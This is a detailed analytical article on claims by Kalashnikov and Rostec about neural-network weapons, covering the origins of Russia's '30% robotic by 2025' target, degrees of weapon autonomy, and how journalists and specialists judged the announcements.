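# Kalashnikov, Rostec and Russian arms makers' claims of neural-network autonomous weapons

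## The companies, the Military-Industrial Commission and its robot targets

In July 2017 the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov said it had built a "fully automated" gun mount whose neural network, a program that learns from examples, could identify targets and make decisions. Other Russian arms makers, many of them in the state corporation Rostec, have since made similar claims. Foreign writers often mention these claims alongside a government goal, usually described as making 30% of Russian military equipment robotic by 2025. That goal came from the Military-Industrial Commission, not the arms makers, and predates Kalashnikov's announcement.

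### Kalashnikov, Rostec and the state

Kalashnikov Concern, best known for the AK family of rifles, was also building unmanned vehicles by 2017. It unveiled one, the Soratnik, in September 2016, according to *Red Robots Rising* (2017) by the American analyst Samuel Bendett.

Rostec is a state corporation, a body that the Russian state creates by special law and gives assets to manage. Its assets include shares in a large part of the arms industry. Chatham House, a London research institute, identifies Rostec itself as the developer of the Su-75 Checkmate, a light fighter that Rostec envisages in crewed and uncrewed versions.

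Kalashnikov was a state firm in July 2017 in the sense that Rostec, a state corporation, held 51% of it. Private investors had bought the other 49% in 2014 and had a commercial interest in the company's publicity. They became the majority owners within a year or so of the announcement, when Rostec reduced its stake to roughly a quarter.

The Defence Ministry is the arms industry's customer. The Military-Industrial Commission, a state body chaired by the president, sits above both and coordinates arms policy and production. (English-language writers sometimes call it the Military Industrial Committee.) Bendett told a 2020 seminar, published as CNAS's *Transcript from Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), that arms companies led the work on robotics before Russia entered the Syrian war in 2015, often through projects they had started themselves. Afterwards the ministry began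 telling industry what it needed. This change was still recent in the summer of 2017, so a company announcement from then is not by itself evidence of a government order.

### Degrees of autonomy, with a gun turret as the example

Kalashnikov announced a combat module, a powered gun mount with sensors and a control console. Customers can fit it to a vehicle, a ship or a fixed post. The Next Web's *Russia is developing AI missiles to dominate the new arms race* (2017) described the project as an autonomous weapon system. Most of the dispute over Russian weapons of this kind is about whether they are autonomous or only automated.

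A machine-gun turret with a camera beside the barrel is remote-controlled if a soldier at a screen some distance away turns it, recognises the enemy and presses the trigger. It becomes partly automated if software keeps the barrel on a truck once the soldier has marked it, because the turret then performs a set step without a person doing it. A turret can be called automated whether a person or the software decides to fire.

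A gun turret can use a neural network to examine its camera image and draw a box around anything resembling a truck. If the gun fires only after a soldier approves the shot, there is a human in the loop. The turret is an autonomous weapon only if, once someone has switched it on, it selects targets and fires at them without further human action.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) describes two schemes that include intermediate levels of autonomy. One adds a human "on the loop", who supervises a machine that carries on unless stopped, and a human "out of the loop", who neither supervises nor can intervene. The other is a ten-point scale. At level 5 the turret would fire if the soldier approved. At level 6 the soldier would have a limited time to veto the shot, and at level 7 the turret would fire first and inform the soldier afterwards.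 The difference between levels 5 and 6 could be a few lines of software, and the turret would look the same to a visitor at an arms fair.

Terminal guidance is a function of the munition, not the mount. Suppose the turret also carries a missile. The soldier chooses a tank as the target and launches the missile, which automatically steers itself onto that tank in the last part of its flight.

Russia's official position is that a human stays involved in the decision. Bendett said in the CNAS seminar that the military held this position even as the ministry planned fully autonomous weapons for the future, and that its wish list included machines that could recognise targets and use weapons on their own.

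### Where the 30% figure came from

The earliest traceable appearances of the figure date from December 2015 and differ on whose goal it was. A column in The Washington Times (2015) on 14 December said the Defence Ministry aimed to make 30% of Russian military hardware robotic by 2025. At the end of the month, Tamir Eshel wrote in Defense Update that in ten years about 30% of Russian combat power would consist of "remotely-controlled and robotic platforms", under a research programme that the military was pursuing and the commission had approved. Eshel named no document, meeting or official.

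Army Recognition's *In the future Russian army will be equipped with hundreds of land* contains nearly the same sentence as Eshel's article, without attribution. Below it, the article quotes an interview that Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, gave to the military newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda. The quotation is about new robots due to reach the army in 2016 and contains no percentage. The figure may have come from the interview, but that is a guess.

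Later writers mostly repeated the figure from earlier publications. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the commission had set a goal of 30% robotic equipment by 2025, as part of a modernisation effort dating from 2008. Its only source for this was an August 2017 *Wired* article. Its November 2020 edition repeated the goal and cited the same article, but attributed the goal to Russia without mentioning the commission. No commission document with the figure has been found, so the attribution to the commission rests on Eshel's unsourced sentence and the 2018 report.

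Some accounts give the target as 30% of combat power remote-controlled or autonomous by 2030. Only the deadline differs from Eshel's wording, since ten years from December 2015 is 2025. The later date seems more likely to be an error in retelling than a separate decision, but without an original document nobody can rule out a revised plan.

The wording has also changed. By 2026, StrategyPage's *AI Equipped Weapons Proliferating* reported that Russian planners had set a goal in 2014 of making 30% of combat power "autonomous by 2025". This version omits remote control, which came first in Eshel's phrase, and makes the plan sound far more alarming.

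The year 2014 in that retelling matches a real programme. In December of that year Popov announced that the Defence Ministry had approved its own programme for military robotics to 2025, according to Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014). He justified it by the need to protect soldiers, the length of Russia's border and the demands of dangerous places such as the Arctic. The ministry also formed a robotics commission under the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. This was separate from the Military-Industrial Commission, and having two commissions with an interest in robots may have helped to confuse the attribution.

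In the CNAS seminar, Bendett described the 2014 programme as a classified document covering aerial, ground, surface and underwater vehicles. His earlier account in *Red Robots Rising* discusses the programme and Shoigu's commission but gives no percentage. The 30% goal may come from the classified text. The deadline and The Washington Times' attribution of the goal to the ministry are consistent with this, but no public evidence links the goal to the document.

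The figure also appeared in Russian military writing. *Russian Robotics* (2021), a study for the US Army by Timothy Thomas of the MITRE Corporation, cites a 2017 article in the Russian military's *Army Journal* whose author expected robots to make up 30% of the army's weaponry and hardware by 2025. The article gave the figure only as an expectation, and came out two years after the figure had appeared in English.

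### What would count towards the target

The same *Army Journal* article defined a robot as a mechanised system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it "either autonomously or with an operator at a control panel." Both the remote-controlled turret and the autonomous one in the example meet that definition, so an army could reach 30% without any weapons that choose their own targets.

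In other Russian usage, too, "robot" seems to include remote-controlled machines. In August 2014 a Defence Ministry spokesman announced tests of a 900-kilogram "battle robot" to guard missile launch sites. It could carry a 12.7-millimetre machine gun and fight for up to ten hours, and he called it a "remote-controlled firing system", according to The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014). In March 2018 Shoigu said serial production of combat robots might begin that year. Bendett (2018), in *What Moscow Thinks About When It Thinks About War Robots*, took his remarks to imply that the armed forces already had remotely operated combat machines.

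Some Russian authors wanted a stricter definition of "robot". Thomas quotes a 2019 article in the journal *Military Thought* that reserved the word for a system with artificial intelligence that functions independently of a human. Few machines of the time could have met this definition. P. A. Dul'nev, who co-wrote the article, wrote in another paper that year that only a human using remote control could decide to open fire. If the planners had used the strict definition, the target of 30% by 2025 would have been nearly impossible to reach. Eshel's wording and the *Army Journal* article both suggest that they used the looser one.

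Kalashnikov did not need to build an autonomous gun to help the state meet its 30% goal, because a remote-controlled module would have counted. The main accounts of the goal also do not present Kalashnikov's module as a response to it. In 2018 the Congressional Research Service listed the company's plans for machine-learning weapons among examples of Russian research, two paragraphs after the goal. In 2020 it described a Russian combat module capable of identifying targets autonomously and "potentially" of engaging them, again separately from the goal and with different references. The goal and the module appear in the same chapter on Russia, so a reader could easily infer a link that the text does not state.

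### The target year and the figures since

Russia's first armed drone entered service only in late 2020, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*. Bendett put the ministry's drone fleet at just over 2,000 that year, up from fewer than 200 in 2012 and 2013. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 changed the number and kind of machines the army wanted. By August 2024 officials had presented another ten-year defence plan, this one with its own section on artificial intelligence, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024).

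On 8 April 2025 the defence minister, Andrey Belousov, said that industry and volunteer organisations had supplied the military with several hundred ground robots in 2024 and that many more would follow, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025).

Two weeks later Vladimir Putin chaired a meeting of the commission. In his opening remarks, published as the Kremlin's *Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2025), he said that the troops had received more than 1.5 million drones the previous year. He said about 4,000 first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video link, were reaching the front each day, but that these weapons were still in short supply. He asked for faster production of automated systems, especially unmanned boats, and for more Russian-made AI in battle command systems, arguing that the first to use AI in war would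 have huge advantages. The published remarks give no percentage for robots and don't mention a target falling due, although the commission had supposedly set one.

On 17 December 2025, Belousov said that deliveries of unmanned systems with "artificial intelligence elements" had begun that year and that volumes would grow exponentially in 2026, according to TASS's *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025). He specified automatic target acquisition and autonomous navigation but gave no quantity. A drone with both features can find its own way to an area and lock onto a vehicle while a person still approves the attack.

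The fullest outside count, published in April 2026 by the Kyiv think tank StateWatch, covers only ground robots and is based on Russian media, social networks and company registers. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* reports that StateWatch counted 32 models from at least 20 manufacturers, that at least 20 of the models had been seen in combat, and that output was in the hundreds of units a year. The most widely deployed model, the Kuryer, is a remote-controlled tracked carrier with a control range of 3 to 10 kilometres. StateWatch found that Soviet-era arms enterprises contributed little to the sector and that the machines at the front came largely from small, recently founded firms.

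Ukraine's count is higher. In May 2026 Ukraine began listing destroyed Russian ground robots separately, starting the tally at 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press. The figure is a combatant's claim about its enemy's losses and may cover several years or a broader class of machine, so it does not refute an estimate of hundreds a year.

None of these numbers gives a percentage to compare with the target, because the target, in its various forms, was a share of equipment or of combat power, while officials have reported yearly deliveries. Any share of equipment also depends on what is counted. Putin said that over 4,000 armoured vehicles and 180 aircraft and helicopters were delivered in 2024. If the 1.5 million drones are added to those, they make up more than 99% of the items, which would far exceed the target. If drones are left out and "several hundred" ground robots is taken to mean 500,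 the robots make up about 11% of the combined total of ground robots and armoured vehicles. Neither calculation accounts for losses or for the much larger stock of older equipment.

"Combat power" is even harder to measure because it has no agreed unit. Calculating a total would require weighting a small drone that explodes on its first flight against a tank that lasts for months, and no official has published such weights. According to StateWatch, ground robots carried about 0.2% of Russia's total logistics volume, which is one measure of the work they did.

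## What Kalashnikov and other state arms makers announced and displayed

In 2017, Kalashnikov presented its neural-network gun to the public only through a few sentences from three company officials and a display at an arms show.

### The announcement and the display

On 5 July 2017 Sofiya Ivanova, Kalashnikov's communications director, told the state news agency TASS about a "fully automated" combat module. According to TASS's *Kalashnikov gunmaker develops combat module based on artificial intelligence* (2017), neural networks enabled the module to "identify targets and make decisions". That phrase is from TASS's summary of her remarks. In the passages TASS quoted directly, she said only that the company would soon unveil a range of products based on neural networks and planned to show the module at Army-2017, that year's edition of Russia's biggest military exhibition.

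DefenseMirror's *Kalashnikov To Begin Production Of Combat Module Using Neural Network Technologies* (2017) quotes the chief executive, Alexei Krivoruchko, as telling TASS on 19 August that the module could go on any equipment. "We hope, next year the serial production will begin already," he said. He added that the company could not show everything openly but that "the technology is used successfully", without specifying where or by whom. He also told TASS (2017) that the company would present a 20-tonne reconnaissance and strike robot before the end of the year, though not at Army-2017, "for certain reasons".

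Shoigu, then the defence minister, visited Kalashnikov's pavilion on 22 August. TASS's *Russian defense chief tests new neural network-based combat module* (2017) reports that he "tested" the module and a new machine gun, but not whether this meant firing on a range or only trying the controls. TASS wrote that the company had sent its new electric motorcycles, on display in the same pavilion, to the Defence Ministry for testing, but reported nothing similar about the module. It also stated that the module "would go into serial production in 2018", which Krivoruchko had only expressed as a hope.

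Vladimir Dmitriev, then the deputy director for marketing and sales, gave the fullest account of the software at the show. He said that once the system had recognised an object as a potential target, "the neural network can make a decision on how to act". The American gun blog The Truth About Guns, which posted Kalashnikov's video, also quoted an unnamed speaker as saying that the turret could work under a human's remote control "or independently".

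### From detection to firing

A gun of this kind goes through five steps to fire. First, its software detects something in the camera image that stands out from the background, such as a warm or moving shape. The software then classifies the shape, usually by scoring it for each category it has been trained on (person, truck, dog) and accepting a category if the score is high enough. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also produces more false ones. Next, the software tracks the object from frame to frame, so that a truck passing behind a tree still counts as the same truck. The mount then aims, allowing for distance and the target's movement. Finally, either an operator authorizes the shot or the software applies its own rule for firing.

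Neural networks are useful mainly for the first two steps. Machines could do all five without them, as Sergei Abramov, the head of Rostec's conventional weapons division, pointed out at a conference in June 2018. TASS (2018) reported him as saying that some air-defence systems already in service worked automatically from detecting a target to destroying it, but could "hardly be called artificial intelligence" because they followed fixed algorithms and did not learn. He used "AI" to mean a weapon that learns, whether or not a person fires it. He credited Kalashnikov with "certain successes" in AI but named no weapon.

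The 2017 statements cover some of the steps. "Identify targets" means detection and classification, and "fully automated" suggests tracking and aiming too. "Make decisions" could mean choosing which of two trucks to follow, alerting the operator, or opening fire. Dmitriev's "how to act" is hardly clearer. The line about independent operation is the strongest hint of an autonomous weapon, but it would also fit a turret that searches and tracks by itself but waits for approval to fire. Retellings soon dropped this ambiguity. A week after Ivanova's statement, Defense One's *Russian Weapons Maker To Build AI-Directed Guns* (2017) paraphrased her as describing a module that could "identify and shoot at its targets".

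Kalashnikov's statements that summer included no error rates or test conditions, such as distance, weather or the kinds of target used. The company did not say what images the network was trained on. It also gave no rules for firing, including what the gun would do if it lost contact with its operator.

The missing error rates matter because a detector truthfully advertised as 95% accurate could still be wrong about most of the people it flags as combatants. In a hypothetical example, the camera sees 1,000 people, 10 of whom are combatants, and the detector finds 95% of the combatants but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 or 10 combatants and about 50 other people, so only about one flagged person in six would be a combatant.

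Finding every combatant would barely help, because the 50 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would leave about 5 of them, and roughly two in three flagged people would then be combatants. The mix of people in view matters as much as the detector. If half of the 1,000 were combatants, the original detector would flag 475 of them and 25 others, so 95% of the people it flagged would be combatants. A proving ground where most of the figures are targets therefore makes a detector that would be dangerous in a town look accurate. A claim to "identify targets" means little without a false-alarm rate and a description of where the maker measured it.

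### What became of the module

Bendett (2018) wrote in *Russia Is Giving the World a Preview* that no further information about the module appeared between Army-2017 and the opening of Army-2018 in August 2018. Kalashnikov then showed a system that used a neural network to distribute orders among machine-gun modules, boats, special forces and the Soratnik, its unmanned vehicle. The system passed on a target's coordinates after "target confirmation", but Bendett does not make clear whether a person confirmed the target.

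The Soratnik at the show carried an automatic gun station, for which Kalashnikov made much bolder claims than it had in 2017. According to Army Recognition, the company said the station's "combat artificial intelligence" detects, recognises and ranks targets, directs the tracking and "makes a decision about opening fire". A company video showed the station scanning a sector, labelling objects as people or machines, calculating how many shots each needed and firing. In another mode, an operator controls the gun remotely while the software marks and follows targets. If the first mode worked as described, the station would be an autonomous weapon.

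The company said the station could also recognise animals and leave them alone. But a station that can tell people from machines and animals may still be unable to tell a soldier from a civilian, or to recognise that a soldier is surrendering. This would matter less around a closed military site, where nobody is supposed to be, and Kalashnikov suggested using the station to guard perimeters.

In October 2018 the company described a turret with a 12.7-millimetre machine gun to the state-funded outlet Russia Beyond. It seems to be the 2017 module, though it may be a successor. According to Russia Beyond's *Russian AI robots and acoustic military tech* (2018), the turret came with a database of what targets look like, how they move and how much heat they give off, and an operator could switch the AI off. The manufacturer was still testing it, according to the article, and "if successful" it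 might go to military units and important state sites. Krivoruchko had hoped to start serial production that year. No production run, purchase or combat use of the 2017 module or any successor has come to light.

Krivoruchko had moved to the defence ministry, Kalashnikov's customer. Mathieu Boulègue of Chatham House wrote in The National Interest's *Russia's Shifting Defense Establishment* (2018) that he became deputy minister in charge of armament on 13 June 2018, and that his duties included overseeing procurement and the financing of military research. Dmitriev took over at Kalashnikov, at first as acting head. Interfax's *Vladimir Dmitriev confirmed as temporary Kalashnikov CEO* (2018) described Krivoruchko as the owner of 75% of the company minus one share. Boulègue reported a smaller interest, half of a firm that owned the majority shareholder, and wrote that Krivoruchko had put it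 in trust, officially to avoid a conflict of interest.

The man who had promised the module was now in charge of buying weapons for the army, yet no order for it is known. This is modest evidence that the module was not ready or that the army did not want it, but his new position could also have made him wary of favouring his old company.

Kalashnikov said that the Soratnik robot would not enter serial production but that its design solutions could go into other robots, according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018), published in March. Bendett had already written in The National Interest's *Russia's Unmanned Systems Are on the Move* (2017) that the company meant to use the Soratnik as a test-bed and had no plan to mass-produce it, so this was not a cancellation.

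The Soratnik weighed up to seven tonnes, and an operator could drive it from up to 10 kilometres away if nothing blocked the radio signal. The combat robot that the Defence Ministry said troops would receive was a rival, the Degtyarev Plant's Nerekhta. Kalashnikov displayed its most ambitious AI gun on the Soratnik in August 2018, though it did not intend to sell the vehicle in quantity. In February 2019 production of the Soratnik was still not planned, and Dmitriev was promising "some headway" on combat robots at that summer's show, according to Interfax's *Kalashnikov to present new models of combat robots at Army 2019* (2019).

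### Claims since 2023

In more recent announcements, Kalashnikov and Rostec have been more specific about what the software does and, in some cases, how many weapons one person can control. The announcements still omit error rates, and only some make clear who decides to fire.

Rostec's Prometey ("Prometheus") is a kit for converting tanks and troop carriers to remote control while keeping the crew's seats and controls. Rostec's *Ростех создает автоматизированный дорожный каток* (2025), a press release about fitting the kit to a road roller, lists its parts as several cameras, communications equipment, processing units and a console with a joystick. Bekhan Ozdoev, the director of Rostec's weapons division, introduced the kit in July 2023, according to Army Recognition's *Russia introduces Prometheus system to turn military vehicles into remotely controlled robots* (2023). By February 2024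 its developer had finished the design and begun a full cycle of tests. The company told TASS that the kit could "robotise" the jobs of driver and gunner, according to *Prometheus firmware tests for robotic use in armored vehicles underway* (2024).

The autonomy claimed for Prometey is in its driving. Rostec's *One Man Army* (2024), published in August, used the future tense to describe its ability to reach a set point, choose a route and avoid obstacles without an operator. Three months later, *Огонь «Прометея»* (2024), on the Russian news site www1.ru, described the same abilities in the present tense. Army Recognition's *Russia develops new unmanned combat platforms to increase operational efficiency in Ukraine* summarised a Rostec statement of 18 December 2024 that also described a combination of remote control and autonomous navigation.

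The software does not choose targets in any of these accounts. Ozdoev said that Prometey would produce "a combat robot in the full sense of the word" if combined with new fire-control systems, which implies that Prometey alone did not. When the developer showed the kit on a BMP-3 infantry fighting vehicle in Egypt in December 2025, an operator remotely controlled both the vehicle and its weapons, according to www1.ru's *BMP-3 and tanks to become unmanned* (2025).

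Kalashnikov went further in February 2026 with the Rus-PE, a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area, then dives into a target and destroys itself). One soldier can carry and launch it. It has a warhead of one or two kilograms and can fly for 30 minutes. The company said its homing head uses AI to detect and identify targets and has autonomous, semi-autonomous and manual modes, according to TASS's *New Russian kamikaze drone uses AI to identify targets* (2026). Rostec's arms exporter advertised "fully autonomous employment" in Rostec's *Rosoboronexport to Hold World Premieres for Russia’s Latest Weapons* (2026).

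The Rus-PE's degree of autonomy depends on what the operator designates before the dive. Army Recognition's *WDS 2026* (2026), a report from the Riyadh arms show where the munition debuted, says the operator can designate either an area or a specific object. With a specific object, the autonomy is limited to terminal guidance. The Rus-PE is an autonomous weapon if the operator designates only an area and the munition then selects and attacks a target inside it.

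In April Leonid Rokeakh, who heads Kalashnikov's drone exports, described a narrower role for the software. He told TASS, in *Rus-PE munition is modernized in collaboration with its operators* (2026), that the guidance could work without operator input, but that the operator "only confirms that the target is real to avoid errors". That puts a human in the loop, but it isn't clear whether the munition would attack without the confirmation. Valpolini (2026) wrote in *WDS 2026* that the console "allows" the operator to stay in the loop, which suggests that confirmation is optional.

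Company representatives also gave conflicting accounts in Riyadh of whether the Rus-PE was in production. One told Valpolini's magazine that development was complete and that Kalashnikov was looking for its first customer. Another told Army Recognition that serial production would begin soon. A third said the munition was already in production and in service, according to Shephard Media's *World Defense Show 2026* (2026). Rokeakh later mentioned a Defence Ministry specification and a separate export version, so the first and third accounts may refer to different versions, though this explains the second account less easily.

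Rostec was most explicit about human control on 14 April 2026, when it announced a test of a drone swarm. Loitering munitions based on its Supercam drones searched an area, and the first to find a target sent the data to the others. Rostec (2026) said a human operator confirmed the target before the swarm attacked. The neural network identified the targets, set the order of attack and assigned one drone to record the results. One operator could control ten munitions. Rostec called the test preliminary and said it used practice targets on a proving ground, with more tests to follow. It did not disclose how many drones flew, how many hit, or whether anyone tried to jam the links between them.

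The Narval, an anti-drone gun that Rostec's subsidiary Uralvagonzavod showed in Moscow in November 2026, is the recent product most similar to Kalashnikov's turret. Both have a 12.7-millimetre machine gun. The Narval's AI autonomously detects and identifies targets, ignores decoys, judges how threatening each target is and calculates the shot, according to Sputnik's *Russia Rolls Out New AI-Powered Anti-Drone Weapon* (2026). Kalashnikov's 2018 list was similar but also included the decision to open fire. The new claims do include figures: the gun can engage targets moving at up to 80 metres per second, and one person can operate between 4 and 16 of the guns from up to 10 kilometres away.

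Those figures make the missing step more important. A drone at the top speed covers a kilometre in 12.5 seconds, and an operator with 16 guns could not look closely at each of several drones arriving together. The operator might have to approve firing in advance for a whole area of sky and let the guns select the targets. Mistakes would probably be less deadly than with a gun aimed at people, since the most likely false targets are birds and friendly drones, although bullets that miss could hit people on the ground.

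Kalashnikov's latest promise came on 2 November 2026, when its chief executive, Alan Lushnikov, said that many of the company's products already used AI and that the rifle did not yet have it "but will" (Кондратьева, 2026, *Лушников пообещал, что технология ИИ будет даже в автомате*). He did not explain what AI would do in a rifle. He may have meant something like the attachment that a company spokeswoman described to Janes, a defence publisher, in 2021. That attachment would manage target data and make individual soldiers more aware of their surroundings (Fediushko, 2021), which would leave aiming and firing to the soldier.

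## How journalists and analysts judged the announcements

Much of the foreign coverage of Kalashnikov's gun in July 2017 was based on one short TASS dispatch about Sofiya Ivanova's remarks. Defense One and VICE asked Kalashnikov for comment and got no reply. The articles that followed therefore repeated one company statement without independently confirming it.

### How the story spread

The claim grew stronger as outlets repeated it. TASS had defined neural networks in general as "quickly learning" systems that can use acquired experience. RT, the Russian state broadcaster, reported in *Kalashnikov develops fully automated neural network-based combat module* that this module could "learn and make decisions on its own". Task & Purpose, an American military news site, went further in *The Company Behind The AK-47 Is Developing An Autonomous Gun System*, promising "robot guns that learn and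 kill all on their own". Nothing TASS quoted from Ivanova suggests that the gun would keep learning in use. Developers usually train a recognition network in advance and then leave it fixed, partly because tests of a gun that kept changing would soon be out of date.

Defense One's paraphrase added shooting to the story, and Bearing Arms' *Kalashnikov's New Product Line Includes Automated Combat Module* (2017) repeated the paraphrase and credited it to TASS. A day later, The National Interest's *The Company That Built the AK-47 Is Developiong a Real Life 'Terminator'* (2017) republished the Task & Purpose article under a new headline. *Artificial Intelligence Makes Its Way To Defence Sector* (2017), in the defence magazine C4Defence, copied TASS almost word for word and was more accurate than any of these.

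The outlets disagreed about what the gun was. Defense One judged from the photograph published with TASS's dispatch that it fired rounds of about 25 mm, which would make it a light cannon. VICE News described company images of a robot carrying PK machine guns, which fire 7.62 mm bullets, and *Makers of AK-47 assault rifle develops killer AI machines* (2017), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, repeated this. The outlets may have been looking at different pictures, since Kalashnikov had released photographs of several weapons. In 2018 the company described a turret, probably the same product, with a 12.7 mm machine gun, which matches neither account. Since reporters could not establish the calibre, which is a visible feature, they had little chance of finding out what the software did.

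Some outlets nevertheless reported the claim as a capability. New Atlas' *Kalashnikov's new autonomous weapons and the "Terminator conundrum"* said that Russia was "about to demonstrate actual autonomous combat robots", although its own picture captions said that the autonomy was "yet to be demonstrated" and that the weapons still seemed to have human controls. VICE News wrote that the machines would make decisions "on their own", attributing this to Ivanova. RT had also embellished the claim, but noted that it was unclear whether the module would open fire by itself or wait for a human to authorise it.

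### Reasons for doubt in 2017

VICE's *How Worried Should You Be About the AK-47 Company's New Killer Robots?* was the most sceptical article of that month. It treated the announcement as a claim and asked two outsiders about it. Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University called it vague, since the network might be learning only to recognise humans, or the much harder task of recognising an adversary with a weapon. Without knowing which, nobody could say how reliable or predictable the gun would be. Peter W. Singer, who wrote a book on military robotics, was sure that Kalashnikov was working on more autonomous systems and that this one was not fully autonomous. He offered no evidence about the module itself, and his confidence seems to have come from his general knowledge of the field.

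VICE added that Russia had been the slowest of the leading military powers to field sophisticated autonomous systems and had not yet armed its drones. But a gun turret doesn't have to fly or navigate, so a country well behind in armed drones could still build a turret that recognises targets.

Kalashnikov also had a commercial reason to attract attention. Sergey Denisentsev, a Russian expert on the arms trade, said in April 2017, on a visit that included a talk advertised in CSIS's *Russia in the Global Arms Market* (2017), that Russian exporters needed new market niches such as robots. These would require "strong promotional effort", he said, because buyers have to be convinced that they need a new technology. Defense One (2017) reported his figures that month, which showed Russian arms exports rising from $6.12 billion in 2005 to $15.7 billion in 2013 and then dipping. US sanctions had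 also closed the American market to Kalashnikov in 2014. But Denisentsev was speaking about the whole industry, nearly three months before the announcement. His remarks explain why a company might exaggerate but don't show that Kalashnikov did, since a company with a working product would also have promoted it.

Defense One was also cautious because an earlier story about Russian combat robots had been discredited. In December 2015 the state-funded outlet Sputnik reported that ten Russian combat robots had helped Syrian government forces kill about 70 rebels in Latakia province without losing a soldier. Bellingcat's *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* (2016) traced the story to a post published five days earlier by a blogger with no apparent military connections. Bellingcat located the hill and communications tower named in the post and compared them with Syrian television footage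 of the fighting there. The footage showed no robots, and local reports put the death toll at 20 to 25. The blogger's pictures came from training exercises and, in one case, from the war in Yemen. Bellingcat concluded that the robots were almost certainly not used, but acknowledged that Sputnik might have had inside knowledge.

The episode damages Sputnik's credibility more than Kalashnikov's. A different company made the Platform-M, the more numerous of the two robots in the story, and no arms maker appears to have started the rumour. The fake story described the robots as controlled from a Russian command post, so even if true, it would not have been evidence of autonomous weapons.

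### Robert Work's argument

The technology in the announcement was plausible. Lin noted that neural networks could already recognise categories of objects, including faces, and that autonomous robots existed. Defense One also cited a precedent from 2014, when it said Russian missile-force officials announced sentry robots that could spot and shoot at intruders autonomously. That precedent is doubtful, because a Defence Ministry spokesman that year described a robot for guarding missile sites as remote-controlled.

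Several articles relied on an argument by Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary until July 2017. Defense One (2015) had reported it in December 2015. Work's hypothesis, as he called it, was that authoritarian governments see people as weaknesses who cannot be trusted, and so "will naturally gravitate toward totally automated solutions". His evidence was the Soviet "reconnaissance-strike complex", a plan to link sensors directly to long-range weapons, which he said was going to be completely automated. According to Inverse, he also quoted Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, as saying that a fully robotic unit able to conduct operations independently might be possible in the near future.

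Work was speaking about what governments want, 19 months before Kalashnikov's announcement, so his hypothesis is not evidence of whether the module was autonomous, remote-controlled or an empty shell. At most, it raises the likelihood that a Russian customer would want such a gun, and no order for this one is known. Defense One nevertheless quoted him in its article on the gun, and Task & Purpose repeated the quotation in arguing that Russian arms makers appeared to be "leapfrogging" the Pentagon.

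### Use in the debate on a ban

Campaigners and commentators soon brought the gun into the argument over whether to ban autonomous weapons. On 12 July the British roboticist Noel Sharkey tweeted that a "killer robot" was coming soon for Russia, addressing the message to two groups that campaign against such weapons. VICE News and RT both quoted a 2015 open letter from AI researchers, which warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories meant that such weapons would become as widespread as the rifle, and were not referring to anything the company was building.

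New Atlas used the announcement to introduce an argument against a ban. A retired American colonel had co-written an essay imagining a war between one army with fully autonomous robots and another whose robots wait for human approval. The second army would react more slowly, and an enemy could hack the radio links its operators depend on, so restraint would favour the less scrupulous side. The speed argument is strong for defence against missiles or fast drones. The hacking argument is less convincing, because an operator who can see what a robot is doing may notice that something is wrong, and a robot without a link cannot be called off.

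At the United Nations, Russia opposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons or any new regulation of them. Nadibaidze (2022), in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy*, noted that its diplomats called these weapons a technology of the future, while Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, said in 2021 that Russia had begun producing robots able to fight autonomously. She also reproduced the Defence Ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system, which covers unmanned equipment under remote control but excludes munitions. That definition could include a remote-controlled turret but would apparently exclude a loitering munition that chose its own target.

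### Specialists on the Russian military

Specialists read far more Russian material than the reporters of July 2017 had. In March 2018, Bendett worked from officials' statements and Russian reports of trials. Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) collected laws, official statements, product information and military journals for *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a study for the American research organisation CNA. Their work on the military relied more on Russian news reports. They warned that many people who speak and write about AI don't necessarily understand it, and that their study was not mainly a technical review.

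None of the specialists doubted that Russia was seriously interested in more autonomous weapons. In *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots*, a study for Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security that examined Russian journals, press reports and deployments, Allik, Fahey and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that some Western observers dismissed Russian displays as a "Potemkin village". But they argued that the interest among commanders and military theorists was real, and gave a more practical reason for it than Work's. A remote-controlled vehicle needs a radio link, which buildings interfere with and an enemy can intercept, whereas a fully autonomous vehicle could operate without one.

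Analysts were less certain how much autonomy Russia would give its weapons. Edmonds and colleagues found a prevalent view among Russian experts that an operator should stay in the decision cycle. Others predicted total autonomy, partly because of what they believed the United States intended, a suspicion similar to Work's. In March 2023, RAND judged that Russian leaders might endorse fully autonomous systems if these became technically feasible. Allik and colleagues thought the Russian military less constrained by ethics and risk than Western forces. Nadibaidze thought it too simple to say that Russia had no such debate. She pointed to officials' distrust of machines and to the memory of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of a missile attack to be false.

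Specialists mainly doubted the technology and the timetable. Bendett wrote that true battlefield autonomy for ground vehicles was "proving elusive" and that there was little concrete evidence of when the machines might enter service. Three years later, Allik and colleagues still thought Russia was unlikely to be able to deploy AI-enabled autonomous ground vehicles in the near future. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021), a Chatham House paper that drew on Russian official statements, journals and press, reached a similar view. It reported that practically all the drones in service were remote-controlled, that the Uran-9 combat robot had failed multiple times in Syria, and that battles between robots were potentially "many years away". RAND placed Russia behind the United States, Israel and China and expected the sanctions of 2022 to hold it back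 further. These judgements date from 2018 to early 2023, and the war in Ukraine has since changed what Russia needs and builds.

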